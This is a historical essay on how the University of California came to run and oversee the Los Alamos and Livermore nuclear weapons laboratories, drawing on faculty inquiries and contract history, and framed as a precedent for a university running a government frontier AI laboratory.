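# University management of nuclear weapons laboratories, and whether a university could run a government frontier AI laboratory

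## How a university came to run the nuclear weapons laboratories

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, design the nuclear warheads of the United States. The federal government owns both sites, and outside organisations run them under contract. The University of California, a public university that now has ten campuses, ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006 and Livermore alone from 1952 to 2007. It still belongs to the partnerships that run them.

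Defenders of the arrangement held that a university attracted better scientists, protected free inquiry and made the laboratories' advice easier to trust. Critics held that the university lent its name to work it did not control. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence because a government that decided to own a frontier AI laboratory (one that trains models at or near the best current capability) would have to choose someone to run it. The weapons laboratories provide a long record of what happens when a government chooses a university.

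### The wartime contract

The Army turned to the University of California because some of the physicists it needed did not want to work in a military laboratory. In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb), chose the Berkeley theorist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct a new laboratory for bomb design. Groves wanted the laboratory to be military, but some of the scientists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, among them Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, objected. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) reconstructs the university contract as a compromise, under which the staff would begin as civilians and the Army would make them commissioned officers at some point after the start of 1944. Bacher submitted a resignation in advance, to take effect on the day of the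 change, but the change never happened. Groves told the university's president, Robert Gordon Sproul, that the contract was "the best solution to a crucial problem". He said that the best scientists already had war work and were free to choose their jobs, and that a university would suit them better than the military or industry.

When the first outline of a contract arrived on 23 January 1943, the organisers had already picked the site, the equipment and many of the staff, so the university had little left to decide. The outline provided $150,000 for "certain investigations" under Oppenheimer. Robert Underhill, secretary of the university's governing board, the Regents, negotiated for the university. Officials assured him that the project would never employ more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year, but did not tell him or the Regents what it was for. The formal contract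 of 15 April 1943 covered business management and procurement. For security reasons, the university had nobody at Los Alamos with authority equal to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's.

Underhill knew little about the laboratory he was trying to insure. According to *Insuring the Bomb (1944)* (Wellerstein, 2012), in February 1943 he had to coax the Army into telling him that the laboratory was in New Mexico so that he could buy a policy. He did not learn about the bomb until November, when Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron and director of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, came to his office, locked the door, pulled down the curtains and told him. Lawrence did so mainly in the hope that Underhill would work faster. Early in 1944 Groves supplied a list of hazards for insurance purposes: radiation, high explosives and toxic uranium compounds. Nobody told Sproul about the bomb,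 and he got into trouble for guessing in public that the project was a death ray. The university as an institution could not judge whether the work was proper, so it had to rely on the judgement of the few faculty members inside the project, who did understand it.

### Why the university stayed

Underhill had insisted on a clause ending the contract 90 days after hostilities ended, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989), a faculty committee's history and assessment. As early as March 1944 he was telling Oppenheimer to plan for a "tapering off". But Congress spent a year arguing over the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that would take over the bomb programme and a forerunner of today's Department of Energy (DOE), and the Army kept asking for extensions. Sproul said in 1946 that he would be very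 happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", though he wanted to keep Lawrence close to atomic energy. Underhill gave notice that the contract would end on 30 June 1947. The commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, replied that the university was "uniquely qualified" and obtained another year, which Underhill assured the laboratory's director would definitely be the last.

Lawrence changed the outcome because he wanted money from the commission. In the autumn of 1947 he was seeking $9.6 million for his next particle accelerator, the Bevatron, and was competing with Brookhaven, a new government laboratory on the other side of the country. Underhill reminded Sproul that the Regents had always wished to be rid of Los Alamos, but said there was some thought that they might cooperate if it helped to pay for the Bevatron. He also warned that the White House was about to apply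 pressure that the university could hardly resist. In that case, he wrote, everyone should understand "that we are simply lending a name". On 9 January 1948 Wilson and Sproul agreed that the university would act as the commission's agent with only nominal responsibility, and that the commission would carry the rest. Seidel concludes that Lawrence got both his arrangement and the Bevatron.

Pelfrey (2018), in *History's Coils*, dates Sproul's reluctant agreement to a five-year extension to 1947, but the correspondence that Seidel cites shows the two sides still agreeing terms in January 1948. Sproul thought of the arrangement as provisional. "We are now engaged," he said, "but the banns are not to be published" until each party had looked into the other's background and intentions. Later presidents of the university described the laboratories as a public service, performed because the government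 had asked. The government did ask, several times and with some force, but the university also stood to gain an accelerator, and the faculty member who wanted the accelerator pressed hardest for the contract.

The university came to run Livermore through the same connection. After the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, Lawrence and the physicist Edward Teller led the campaign for a fusion bomb, and President Truman ordered its development early in 1950. Teller wanted a second laboratory devoted to it. Lawrence had a site at Livermore, about 35 miles east of Berkeley, where one of his accelerator projects was failing, and early in 1952 he decided it would suit Teller. The commission and the Regents approved, and by September the university had contracts for both laboratories. The official reason for having two was that they would compete for people and programmes and so keep the country ahead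 of the Soviet Union, though nobody seems to have asked what it meant for competing laboratories to share an employer.

### Who did what under the contract

The wartime improvisation became a standard American arrangement called the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and an outside operator employs and manages the staff. Britain, France and the Soviet Union ran their weapons design directly. Los Alamos and Livermore also belong to a narrower legal category, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) counts 42 of these, 16 of them under DOE. An agency may set one up only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The center gets unusual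 access to government data, staff and facilities. Its contract lasts up to five years, and the agency can renew it. In exchange for this access, the center must work in the public interest, remain objective and independent, and avoid conflicts of interest. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Because a contractor employs the staff, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply.

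The 1989 report of the University of California Academic Senate describes how this division of labour worked at the two weapons laboratories. The contracts were about 140 pages each, and the parties renegotiated them every five years.

The government owned the sites and paid the salaries, but the roughly 16,000 staff were employees of the university and received its pensions and other benefits. DOE had to approve the salary of everyone earning $60,000 or more, about 3,500 people, or over a fifth of the workforce. It also had to approve sabbatical-style paid leave. The university official responsible complained about the time spent negotiating these approvals.

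The university gained more say in choosing directors over the years. Groves picked Oppenheimer, and then picked his successor, Norris Bradbury, without consulting the university. By the 1980s the Regents selected the directors, and the Secretary of Energy had to agree to their choice.

The government controlled the laboratories' programme of work throughout. The contracts called for "very close collaboration" over its direction and emphasis, but the university's president left each laboratory director to negotiate programmes and budgets with DOE. David Gardner, president from 1983 to 1992, told the Senate committee that he found it inconceivable for the university to advise the government on one weapons system over another. DOE objected when Gardner's predecessor, David Saxon, proposed stronger university oversight. Duane Sewell, the official in charge of defence programmes, answered in 1981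 that a weapons contractor must carry out its responsibilities and not "subject them to the crucible of public debate."

Liability had been Underhill's great worry in 1943. The university addressed it with a principle of "no gain/no loss", which its negotiators were still defending around 1990. Under this principle the university should neither profit from the laboratories nor lose money on them, so the financial risk stayed largely with the government. The university received a yearly management allowance, which was $12.25 million in the 1989 fiscal year. About $2.4 million of that paid for the university's own administrative costs. The State of California took 55 percent of the remainder to offset its support for the university, and the last $4.4 million or so went into a fund for research, buildings and planning. The two laboratories together spent about $1.88 billion that year, so the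 allowance was about two-thirds of one percent of the money the university nominally managed.

### Mutuality and the absentee landlord

Both sides called the relationship "mutuality". In the preamble to the contracts they promised to work "in a spirit of friendly cooperation", and in other clauses to keep each other informed and reach an understanding before either acted. Pelfrey writes that in practice DOE set the goals, but the laboratories had wide freedom in how to reach them, and DOE could not fire their employees. The two parties settled disagreements by discussion, including those over the cost of machines that nobody had built before. The small fixed payment was symbolically important because it let the university think of itself as performing a service and not as a government contractor. But the contracts also reserved to DOE "general control over the contract work" and full access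 to information about it.

In 1970, a faculty committee called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord" and described its management as "nominal" and the Regents' role as "largely ornamental". In a 1992 paper issued by Los Alamos itself, Seidel similarly concluded that the university supplied procurement and personnel services but did not meaningfully direct the work.

This seems to conflict with Pelfrey's judgement that in the era of mutuality the balance of power lay largely on the university's side. The two accounts are consistent if the power belonged to the laboratories and not to the university above them. Laboratory directors had standing in Washington and friends in Congress who kept them funded. The university's contract helped to keep DOE at a distance from laboratory staff, and hardly anyone in the university's administration was directing the laboratories.

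The mutual partnership between the government and the university weakened well before the university lost sole control of the laboratories. From 1989, DOE sent "Tiger Teams" to inspect environmental and safety procedures. One visit to the university's unclassified laboratory at Berkeley involved 61 people, lasted five weeks and produced a 700-page report. In the 1992 contracts, the university accepted more risk in return for a larger fee that depended on measured performance. In 1995, a task force advising the Secretary of Energy concluded that the GOCO system had decayed into something close to direct government operation. Anyone who uses the laboratories as a model needs to specify the period, because the independence that admirers remember existed mostly in the first three or four decades.

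### Competition, and the operators since 2006

A run of scandals at Los Alamos gave DOE its reason to seek other bidders. In March 1999 news broke that the laboratory had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who worked on weapons codes and whom the FBI suspected of spying for China. The FBI had forbidden the laboratory's director to tell the university's president about the investigation. Lee spent 278 days in jail, pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information and went free in September 2000, when the judge told him that the government's actions had embarrassed the nation. In June 2000, while Lee was still in jail, two hard drives of classified data went missing for about two weeks before turning up behind a copying machine. In 2002 the laboratory faced allegations of unauthorised charges and misuse of purchase cards, and managers fired two employees who had taken such concerns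 to DOE. The university's auditors examined 170,000 transactions and found only $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in questionable costs, against a purchasing budget of $120 million. A senior DOE official judged that the department shared the blame and that the laboratory's science had not suffered. But in April 2003 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who had championed the university for years, called for open competition, and DOE put the contract up for bids.

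A university official had written in 1991 that "one does not compete to perform a public service". The university competed anyway. DOE now required any bidder to bring a partner for the business side, raised the fee to interest private firms, and refused to negotiate terms. The university joined with the engineering company Bechtel and others, and won both laboratories. The operators since the founding have been:

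- **Los Alamos, 1943 to 2006:** the University of California alone.
- **Los Alamos, 2006 to 2018:** Los Alamos National Security (LANS), a for-profit partnership of the university, Bechtel and other companies.
- **Los Alamos, since 1 November 2018:** Triad National Security, a non-profit partnership of the university, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation.
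- **Livermore, 1952 to 2007:** the University of California alone.
- **Livermore, since 2007:** Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS), a for-profit partnership of the university, Bechtel and other companies.

LANS lost its contract after safety and management failures. In the worst of these, a badly packed waste barrel burst in 2014 and closed an underground repository for about three years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that has overseen the weapons laboratories since 2000, chose Triad from four bids in June 2018. Exchange Monitor reported that the terms on offer allowed fees of up to $50 million a year. The contract ran for five years with five one-year options, and NNSA (2019) estimated its value at $2.5 billion a year. NNSA exercised all five options together in December 2022, and the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management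 Contracts* (2026) lists the end date as 31 October 2028. Minutes of the University of California Regents (2026) put the end in September 2028, but October fits a ten-year term that began on 1 November 2018.

Livermore's contract runs longer. NNSA extended it without competition in November 2024, to 30 September 2031 with an option for one more year, as the University of California announced at the time, though DOE's list of July 2026 still showed the old expiry date of 30 September 2026. The current members of LLNS are the university, Bechtel, BWXT and Amentum, and a university appointee chaired its board in 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026). The Regents' minutes of January 2026 record that the two weapons laboratories had earned a combined $38.4 million, more than the $30 million the university had expected.

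### Three claims for a university operator

The case for the university comes down to three claims, and each rests on a mechanism that evidence could support or undermine.

**Talent** is the oldest reason for using a university. Groves wanted one in 1943 because physicists would sign on with it. In the 1980s, staff who met the Senate committee said they were proud to work for the University of California, liked the "campus-like" atmosphere and thought the benefits excellent. Prestige, benefits and an academic setting supposedly draw people who could work elsewhere and would turn down a ministry or an arms company. But the Congressional Research Service makes clear that any contractor is free from federal pay and hiring rules, so a company or a research institute could offer that part of the advantage too. A recruiting advantage counts in the university's favour only if it goes beyond what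 the GOCO form gives every operator.

**Openness** means freedom to publish, exchange ideas with outsiders and disagree in public, within the limits of secrecy. The university is supposed to protect this freedom by standing between the scientists and DOE, which pays for their work but does not employ them. Because their employer has a tradition of free inquiry to defend, a physicist who contradicts official policy should be safer at Livermore than in a government office. Staff told the Senate committee that the university deterred DOE from "reaching in". But the government still decides what is secret and which projects get money, and every member of staff needs a security clearance, so an official could try to silence a scientist without going through the university.

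**Legitimacy** is the claim that scientists, faculty and the public have better grounds to accept a laboratory's work as proper, and its advice as honest, when a disinterested public body stands behind it. Saxon and Gardner both made a similar argument. They said that elected leaders decide whether the country needs nuclear weapons, and that so long as it does, the university performs a public service by running the laboratories and seeing that Congress and the president get unbiased advice. This depends on the university having little to gain from any particular answer, and an allowance of under one percent of the budget is more consistent with that than the Bevatron bargain is. It also depends on the university knowing enough about the work to vouch for it. Yet Gardner, who made the public-service argument as often as anyone, told the Senate committee that he would accept no arrangement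 that put the university "into the loop regarding budget and program".

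## What the university's own inquiries found

Between 1970 and 2003, eight University of California committees and one DOE advisory board examined the university's role at the weapons laboratories. They disagreed about whether the university should stay, but most of them, including several that wanted it to stay, found that it left the running of the laboratories largely to their directors and DOE.

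The committees' conclusions depended a good deal on who had appointed them. The university's president or DOE appointed four of the nine bodies, and all four favoured keeping the arrangement. Only Academic Senate committees found against it, in 1989 and January 1996, although other Senate committees wanted to keep it.

| Date | Body | Appointed by | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Zinner committee | Academic Senate | Stay, with substantial changes |
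| 1978 | Gerberding committee | University president | Stay; for a majority, only with significant changes |
| 1979 | Energy Research Advisory Board | DOE | Stay, with a new non-profit operator as the fallback |
| 1989 | Jendresen committee | Academic Senate | Leave (six of eight members) |
| May 1990 | Scientific and Academic Advisory Committee | University president | Renew the contracts |
| January 1996 | Committee on research policy | Academic Senate | Hold a faculty vote on leaving |
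| February 1996 | President's Council on the National Laboratories | University president | Renew the contracts |
| April 1996 | Coleman subcommittee | Academic Senate | Stay, with changes |
| February 2003 | Subcommittee on the DOE laboratories | Academic Senate | Took staying as given |

### The board of overseers

The first inquiry came out of the Vietnam War. In May 1969 Andrew Imbrie, a Berkeley professor, asked the assembly of the University of California Academic Senate for a committee on whether the university's relationship with the two laboratories was appropriate. The committee was formed two weeks later under Paul Zinner, a political scientist at Davis, and finished in March 1970, according to the Senate's 1989 report. All but one of its members thought the relationship acceptable in principle. According to Pelfrey, they were more troubled by the university's "failure to assume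 leadership" over the laboratories than by its sponsorship of weapons research. They wanted tighter administrative control, a larger role in making policy, more benefit to education and a smaller share of weapons work. The dissenter, the UCLA geophysicist George Wetherill, called weapons development "an unfit business for the University of California".

The faculty endorsed the report in a ballot, but the 1972 contract hardly changed. The university president's office made its searches for laboratory directors more open and set up a scientific advisory committee. Between 1970 and 1980, the military share of the budget fell from 68 to 52 percent at Los Alamos and from 86 to 69 percent at Livermore, as the energy crisis brought in federal money for other research. When the federal government cut the energy programmes in the 1980s, the military share rose above three-quarters at both laboratories.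 The university had little visible influence on either change.

California's new governor, Jerry Brown, kept voicing doubts about the contracts, and a Berkeley campaign group wanted both laboratories converted to civilian research. In response, David Saxon, the university's president from 1975, appointed a new committee in mid-1977 under William Gerberding, a political scientist and senior administrator at UCLA. The committee reported in February 1978 that very little had changed since Zinner's committee began work. The members unanimously agreed that the university should continue, but most of them said it should do so only if there were significant changes, above all a board of overseers "with trusteeship functions". The Regents would create the board within a year from among themselves, the faculty and outsiders, and it would continually survey all of the laboratories' programmes and policies.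 According to *DOE studies university management of nuclear weapons labs*, a July 1979 news article from the American Institute of Physics, the overseers would have held full security clearances and reported directly to the Regents.

Gerberding's committee wanted the overseers to make sure that the laboratories' contributions to policy were objective and of high quality, and that the laboratories did not become isolated. It thought the university's management could be morally and intellectually responsible only if the university reviewed the whole programme. The committee did not want the overseers to choose weapons, and it accepted that the university could not "formally and directly influence" national weapons policy. The UC President's Council on the National Laboratories' *Recommendation Regarding Continued University of California Management* (1996) later repeated that statement with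 approval.

DOE opposed the board. The Secretary of Energy, James Schlesinger, asked his department's Energy Research Advisory Board to review the options for managing the laboratories, and a study group interviewed more than 100 people from government, the university and the laboratories. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Labs chaired the group, which included Harold Agnew, who had just resigned as director of Los Alamos, Michael May of Livermore, and Gerald Tape of Associated Universities, the consortium that ran Brookhaven. The group recommended that the university continue, but blamed some recent "faltering" on the university's inattention to the laboratories' needs. Agnew had announced his resignation in the autumn of 1978, and the Regents did not fill the post until the end of the following May. The group attributed the delay to the Regents' unfamiliarity with the job and with the senior people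 at the laboratories. If the university left, the group's first choice was a new non-profit corporation with its own trustees. It wanted one operator for both laboratories, so that they would compete over technical work and not over salaries or lobbying.

Six of the advisory board's 26 members signed a statement objecting that the study group's members had too much in common, that the public had no input, and that the report understated the opposition inside the university. The Senate's 1989 committee later described the board's recommendation as unanimous. That may be literally right, since the six objected to process and scope, but it makes the study look less contested than it was.

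Buchsbaum's group gave the idea of overseers some support. It wrote that the laboratories chiefly needed the Regents, "or an appropriate trusteeship group", to become familiar with their programmes. But DOE did not change its position, and Congress backed its view that these were national facilities by renaming them "national laboratories". Saxon's office dropped the proposed board. William Fretter, a university vice-president, proposed a weaker version without full clearance, but that also failed. The university settled for a Regents' oversight committee, a special assistant for laboratory affairs in the president's office, and a reorganised scientific committee.

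DOE objected even to milder plans for oversight. In his 1981 letter refusing to open weapons contracts to public debate, Duane Sewell also complained that the university wanted to "intertwine its contractual obligations with its academic responsibilities". His concern was reasonable. In May 1979 Governor Brown had asked the Regents to give up Los Alamos and keep Livermore only for non-weapons work, and overseers who answered to the Regents could have made a dispute about warheads part of Californian politics. Saxon's successor, David Gardner, ruled out any university role in choosing weapons. He did so some years after the board had failed, so his refusal can explain at most why nobody revived the idea.

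### Five criteria for a public service

In September 1985 the Regents decided, in a split vote, to negotiate new contracts. The Academic Council, the Senate's executive body, had stayed out of the discussion because it had no sound basis for saying what the faculty thought. To be better prepared next time, it set up a committee of eight under Malcolm Jendresen, a professor of dentistry at San Francisco. The other members were two physicists, an applied scientist, a political scientist, an economist, a historian and a philosopher. The committee studied the contracts and earlier reports, questioned Gardner and his officials, and consulted outside experts, some of whom had held senior posts at national laboratories. It also visited both laboratories and interviewed every employee who asked for a meeting.

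The university had always justified the contracts as a public service, so the committee asked what sort of public service is appropriate to a university. It proposed five criteria:

1. The activity supports the university's primary missions of teaching and research.
2. It is consistent with the university's essential commitment to freedom of expression.
3. The university can perform it at least as effectively as other institutions can.
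4. It has no serious adverse effects on the university.
5. It contributes to human well-being.

The committee treated the first four criteria as flexible, so strength on one could make up for weakness on another. But it required every activity to contribute to human well-being, because one that did not could not be a proper public service. When the Academic Council circulated the report in November 1989, it warned that several Council members thought some of the criteria were out of line with current university practice.

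The committee acknowledged that the laboratories published as much as most academic institutions. But about three-quarters of their budgets went to military programmes, and weapons development had no direct connection with the university's teaching or research. Classified work took up only about a quarter of each laboratory's budget, but work in secure facilities, where visitors needed an escort, took up 75 percent at Los Alamos and 55 percent at Livermore. In 1988 the university formalised its funding for joint research in two grant programmes. They attracted 89 proposals and funded ten, for a total of $1.05 million, or 0.06 percent of the laboratories' combined budgets. Faculty and students from other universities also used the laboratories, and the committee doubted that the contract was critical to access.

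The committee found almost no restrictions on publishing unclassified research, and thought laboratory scientists were at least as free to speak as staff at similar organisations. They were less free than professors because they had no tenure and because DOE and the Department of Defense set their priorities. At Los Alamos, the director also made the final decision on appeals against dismissal, whereas at Livermore an independent hearing officer could make a binding decision.

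The committee worried more about the laboratories as institutions than about individual scientists. It asked whether the laboratories had a "mind-set" in favour of continued weapons development, which could bias their advice to Washington however free each scientist was to speak. William Frazer, the university's senior vice-president for academic affairs, told the committee that the university's presence widened the range of opinion, but that the laboratories were "inherently not going to give a balanced view". This is better evidence than the same remark from a protester, because Frazer was an official who dealt with the laboratories. The federal government did not always want a wider range of opinion. In 1988 the Secretary of Energy, John Herrington, told a Livermore audience that he did not want scientists taking opposite sides in public if it would damage the laboratory.

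The committee concluded that classified work is inherently inconsistent with a university's commitment to free expression. That is a reason for a university to avoid secret research, but it doesn't show whether the university made the laboratories more open than they would otherwise have been. On that question the committee had testimony but no measurements, and nobody had documented an effect in either direction. Walter Kohn, a physicist on the committee, told Clemmitt in *U. Of California Debates Its Role In Managing Federal Weapons Labs* that it had "never been documented" that discussion was more open at Los Alamos and Livermore than at laboratories under other management.

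The university did better on effectiveness. All the outside experts told the committee that no organisation could run the laboratories more effectively, though several thought that others could do it just as well. The committee agreed that the university was probably as effective as any operator, and one member would have called it more effective. But the committee found the university's oversight "far from satisfactory". The Regents' oversight committee did little of substance beyond selecting directors, and the president's scientific committee looked almost exclusively at technical quality. Until late 1988 the president's office had only one staff member monitoring the laboratories, which critics complained about in the Los Angeles Times article *UC Will Increase Its Supervision of Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*. Gardner's office then announced that it would add three liaison officers, but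 had appointed only one by October 1989.

The finding of weak oversight is well supported, because contracts, documents and interviews could show who approved salaries and who reviewed programmes. The judgement that the university was unsurpassed has weaker support. The same sources could not show how Los Alamos would have done under a company or a non-profit corporation, so the experts were making an informed guess about laboratories that had never had another operator. Kohn and his fellow physicist Anne Kernan did visit Oak Ridge, which a company managed, but one visit could not settle the question. Auditors could test narrower matters. GAO's *DOE Management* (1991), a statement from the audit office of the US Congress, described serious inventory losses and inadequate controls over property, classified documents and foreign influence on subcontractors at laboratories the university ran.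 Those faults count against the university's administration, but without a comparison they do not show that another operator would have avoided them.

The committee's main evidence of harm to the university was the time senior officials spent on the laboratories. The president's office estimated that he gave them two weeks a year. The senior vice-president for academic affairs gave them up to a fifth of his time, and more than 20 central offices dealt with them in some way. DOE paid the direct costs but could not replace the attention that officials gave to the laboratories. Fred Gaines, a former student member of the Regents, pointed out that the board's oversight committee had met six times during his term, while the full board had held one brief discussion of undergraduate education. Gardner said that bad publicity had harmed the university's reputation. The only tangible benefits he could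 name were the unallocated part of the management fee and more opportunities for collaboration. The committee added that decades of dispute over the laboratories had divided faculty, students, administrators and Regents.

The committee complained that the laboratories took two weeks of the president's year, and also that the university supervised them too little. Two weeks is not much for two organisations with 16,000 employees between them, and the two complaints are consistent only if proper supervision would have taken much more time and staff, as it did. Pelfrey records that one scientist-manager and a secretary once handled laboratory administration in the president's office, and that the system of measured performance introduced in 1992 raised the number to more than 20 people. During the troubles that began with the Wen Ho Lee case, the university's auditor alone made 42 visits to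 Los Alamos in a single year.

The committee gave no answer on human well-being, the only criterion that could have decided the matter by itself. Some people believe that developing nuclear weapons deters war, while others believe it makes war more likely. The members thought it inappropriate to instruct their colleagues on this question, so they left it to each professor's conscience.

Seven of the eight members found that the university's operation of the laboratories did not satisfy the criteria. Six wanted the university to phase out its responsibility in an orderly way while continuing to cooperate in teaching and research. The other two, at least one of whom also found the criteria unmet, were not yet convinced that a complete break was necessary and suggested a separate corporate body within the university's legal structure.

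### The renewed argument of the 1990s

The faculty voted for a phase-out in the spring of 1990. In May the president's Scientific and Academic Advisory Committee, which Jendresen's group and Frazer had both criticised for taking too narrow a view of its job, recommended renewal. Gardner passed the recommendation on to the Regents, who renewed the contracts. In the Los Angeles Times' *UC President Asks Renewal of Pacts for Weapon Labs*, published that September, Gardner argued that leaving could put valuable national laboratories at risk. He also expected the easing of the Cold War to bring more unclassified energy research open to faculty and students.

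The new contracts took effect in 1992, and the Senate soon asked its standing committee on research policy to assess them. Nine faculty members under Warren Gold, a professor of medicine at San Francisco, spent 18 months consulting 26 people, including laboratory managers and their critics. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy* (1996) found that weapons were still a primary function of both laboratories, contrary to Gardner's hopes. The committee also applied Jendresen's five criteria and again found them unmet on balance.

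Gold's committee acknowledged that oversight had improved. Outside reviewers now assessed the laboratories' science, and a new President's Council on the National Laboratories graded it. But the university had hired its chief laboratory administrators from the laboratories, and they returned there when their terms ended. Another 30 to 35 people in the oversight office had come from DOE laboratories. DOE paid the legal fees even when a laboratory lost a case for unjust dismissal, so neither the laboratory's managers nor the university had a financial reason to improve. The committee also thought the university had done little to protect dissenting scientists.

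The committee saw some of the contract's supposed benefits as a problem. It argued that if the university managed the laboratories as a public service, its faculty should get no preferential access to their facilities or funds. The more the university gained from the management fee, by then $25 million a year, the harder it became to regard the university as disinterested. The university's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, for example, drew about half of its $2 million budget from the DOE contract. According to the committee, the institute got this money as part of a bargain to win faculty support for renewal. The argument has force, but it is hard to reconcile with Jendresen's criteria, under which a public service should support the university's teaching and research. Gold's committee counted some of that support as a conflict of interest.

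The President's Council answered in February. It had about 20 members and was chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell. For this report, it excluded members who were laboratory directors or university officials. The council argued that a public university is open to scrutiny, which counteracts the closed culture that secrecy can produce. It also thought the university was too large and prestigious to become dependent on the fee, and could therefore resist pressure from DOE. President Clinton had just committed the country to negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Without tests, nobody could check an ageing warhead by exploding one like it, so the government would depend more heavily on the judgement of the laboratories' scientists.

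The council thought officials' time was well spent. It said that if the president disagreed, he could appoint a full-time official and pay the salary from the fee. The university created a vice-presidency for laboratory management in 2001. The council's evidence for the laboratories' independence was weaker. It stated that they had contradicted government officials "on a number of occasions in recent years", but gave no examples. The council had also done most of the oversight it praised, so it was partly judging its own work.

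The University of California Academic Senate's *DOE Labs Issue Comes Front and Center* (1996) reports that four present and former Senate leaders who served as faculty representatives to the council also attacked Gold's report. They accused it of mixing ethical questions with factual ones, and warned that a yes-or-no vote would cost the faculty its influence over the contract's terms. Gold replied that the faculty had voted in 1990 to leave and had got a better contract because of it. Pelfrey gives DOE most of the credit for the later changes in oversight, which seems more likely than Gold's explanation. DOE had told the university that it would need to see planned improvements before deciding whether to open the 1992 contracts to competitors, and the Regents could ignore a faculty vote more easily than a demand from DOE.

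In April 1996 the Academic Council adopted a contrary report by a four-person subcommittee under Lawrence Coleman, chair of the Senate at Davis. The University of California Academic Senate's *UC Should Retain Management Of DOE Labs, Council Says* (1996) reports that the subcommittee wanted to keep the contracts and reform them. The subcommittee agreed with Gold that the university delegated most oversight to laboratory executives, and thought this impaired one of the main advantages of university management. It asked for a faculty seat on the team negotiating the contracts, a guaranteed share of laboratory budgets for unclassified research, better protection for free speech, and an end to the constant movement of staff between the laboratories and the oversight offices. The two committees differed mainly over whether the university could reform the relationship. Gold had reason to be pessimistic,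 because faculty committees had been asking for more active management since 1970 with modest results.

In a debate with Gold that month, Charles Shank, director of the university's unclassified laboratory at Berkeley, warned against assuming that DOE would let the university give up the weapons laboratories and keep his (Kolb, *Academic Forum debates UC management of DOE labs*).

In May 1996 DOE announced that it would negotiate extensions of all three contracts without inviting other bidders. Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, said that the programme for maintaining warheads without testing needed stability. The University of California Academic Senate's *DOE Decides to Extend Lab Contracts; Regents Expected to OK Negotiations* (1996) reports that her deputy, Charles Curtis, said faculty opposition had also played a role, because a competition would have given the Regents a potentially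 divisive choice about whether to bid. The faculty's opposition may therefore have helped the university keep the contracts.

### Lending a name

In the autumn of 2000 DOE suddenly proposed another extension, and the research policy committee had six weeks to advise on it. The committee replied that this was too little time to do so properly, but acquiesced. A subcommittee led by Henry Abarbanel of San Diego and Lovell Jarvis of Davis then spent about 18 months visiting the campuses and the laboratories, where it met technical staff separately from managers. Its findings appeared in February 2003 in the University of California Academic Senate's *Interim Report to the University of California Committee on Research Policy*.

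The subcommittee did not ask whether the university should leave, because it thought the Regents unlikely to change their minds. It believed that the university's prestige, pension plan and resident tuition rates for the children of Los Alamos staff helped the laboratories recruit, and that the university helped scientists give Washington unwelcome advice. It did not compare the university with another operator to support either belief. Even this sympathetic group concluded that the university sponsored the laboratories rather than managing them in the usual sense, and wrote that it "lends its good name to their operation". Robert Underhill had warned in the 1940s that the university would be lending its name in this way.

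The critics' central argument is that a university vouches for whatever it lends its name to, and that it has no basis for vouching for a weapons programme it neither shapes nor reviews. Faculty at UCLA made the same argument about candour when the subcommittee visited. They said that unless the university actively managed the laboratories and gave their staff some academic freedom, it was not enabling them to "speak truth to power".

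Defenders replied that a contractor should not make national policy. James Kane, the university's liaison with the laboratories, repeated Saxon and Gardner's public-service argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Regents Will Ask Selves*. Ronald Brady, who led the negotiations for the 1992 contracts, said that once the government had decided to build weapons, it should leave the scientists to build them.

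This is a good answer to Zinner's committee, which wanted the university to have a larger part in making policy. The Regents govern a state university, and nobody chose them to decide which warheads the country needs. But it is a poor answer to Gerberding's committee, because overseers with clearances could have judged whether the laboratories' advice was complete and honest without choosing any weapons. Gardner had good reason to refuse to compare weapons systems for the government, but that did not justify the university knowing so little about the advice its own employees were giving.

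After 1992 the university knew more about the laboratories' work, because Drell's council reviewed their science each year. The council rated it "excellent to outstanding", although Drell told the Regents to treat the numerical scores with scepticism. The university therefore had fair grounds to vouch for the laboratories' technical quality, but much weaker grounds to vouch for the candour of their advice, since many of its own overseers came from the laboratories and expected to return.

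A university might shield a laboratory's scientists from DOE even if it does not manage the laboratory and its leaders do not understand the scientists' work. Buchsbaum's group valued the arrangement partly because it wanted weapons scientists to be "as independent as possible from bureaucratic and political restraints". The finding that the university did not really manage the laboratories therefore weakens the claim of legitimacy much more than the claim of openness, which depends on what happened to scientists who needed protection.

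Lending its name also exposed the university to blame. The 2003 subcommittee observed that when a laboratory overran its budget or lost disk drives, people accused the university of mismanaging events in which it had "little if any say". The subcommittee proposed a standing Senate committee on the laboratories, and the University of California Academic Senate's *Statement of the Academic Council* (2006) shows that one existed by that year. By then the university was already sharing control of Los Alamos with Bechtel.

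## Faculty votes, protest and the Regents' decisions

Four faculty ballots between 1970 and 2004 are the best evidence of whether University of California professors accepted the university's management of the laboratories, because the committees that studied the laboratories had only a few dozen members between them. Most of those who voted supported it in 1970, opposed it in 1990 and supported it again in 1996 and 2004. Only the Regents could end the university's contracts, and they kept the contracts throughout.

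| Year | Question | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Should the university sever its ties with the weapons laboratories? | 3,990 voters | 57% no, 43% yes |
| 1990 | Should it phase out its management of them? | 4,791 voters (42 to 45%) | 64.4% yes, 35.6% no |
| 1996 | Should it renew its laboratory contracts? | Fewer voters than in 2004 | 61% yes, 39% no |
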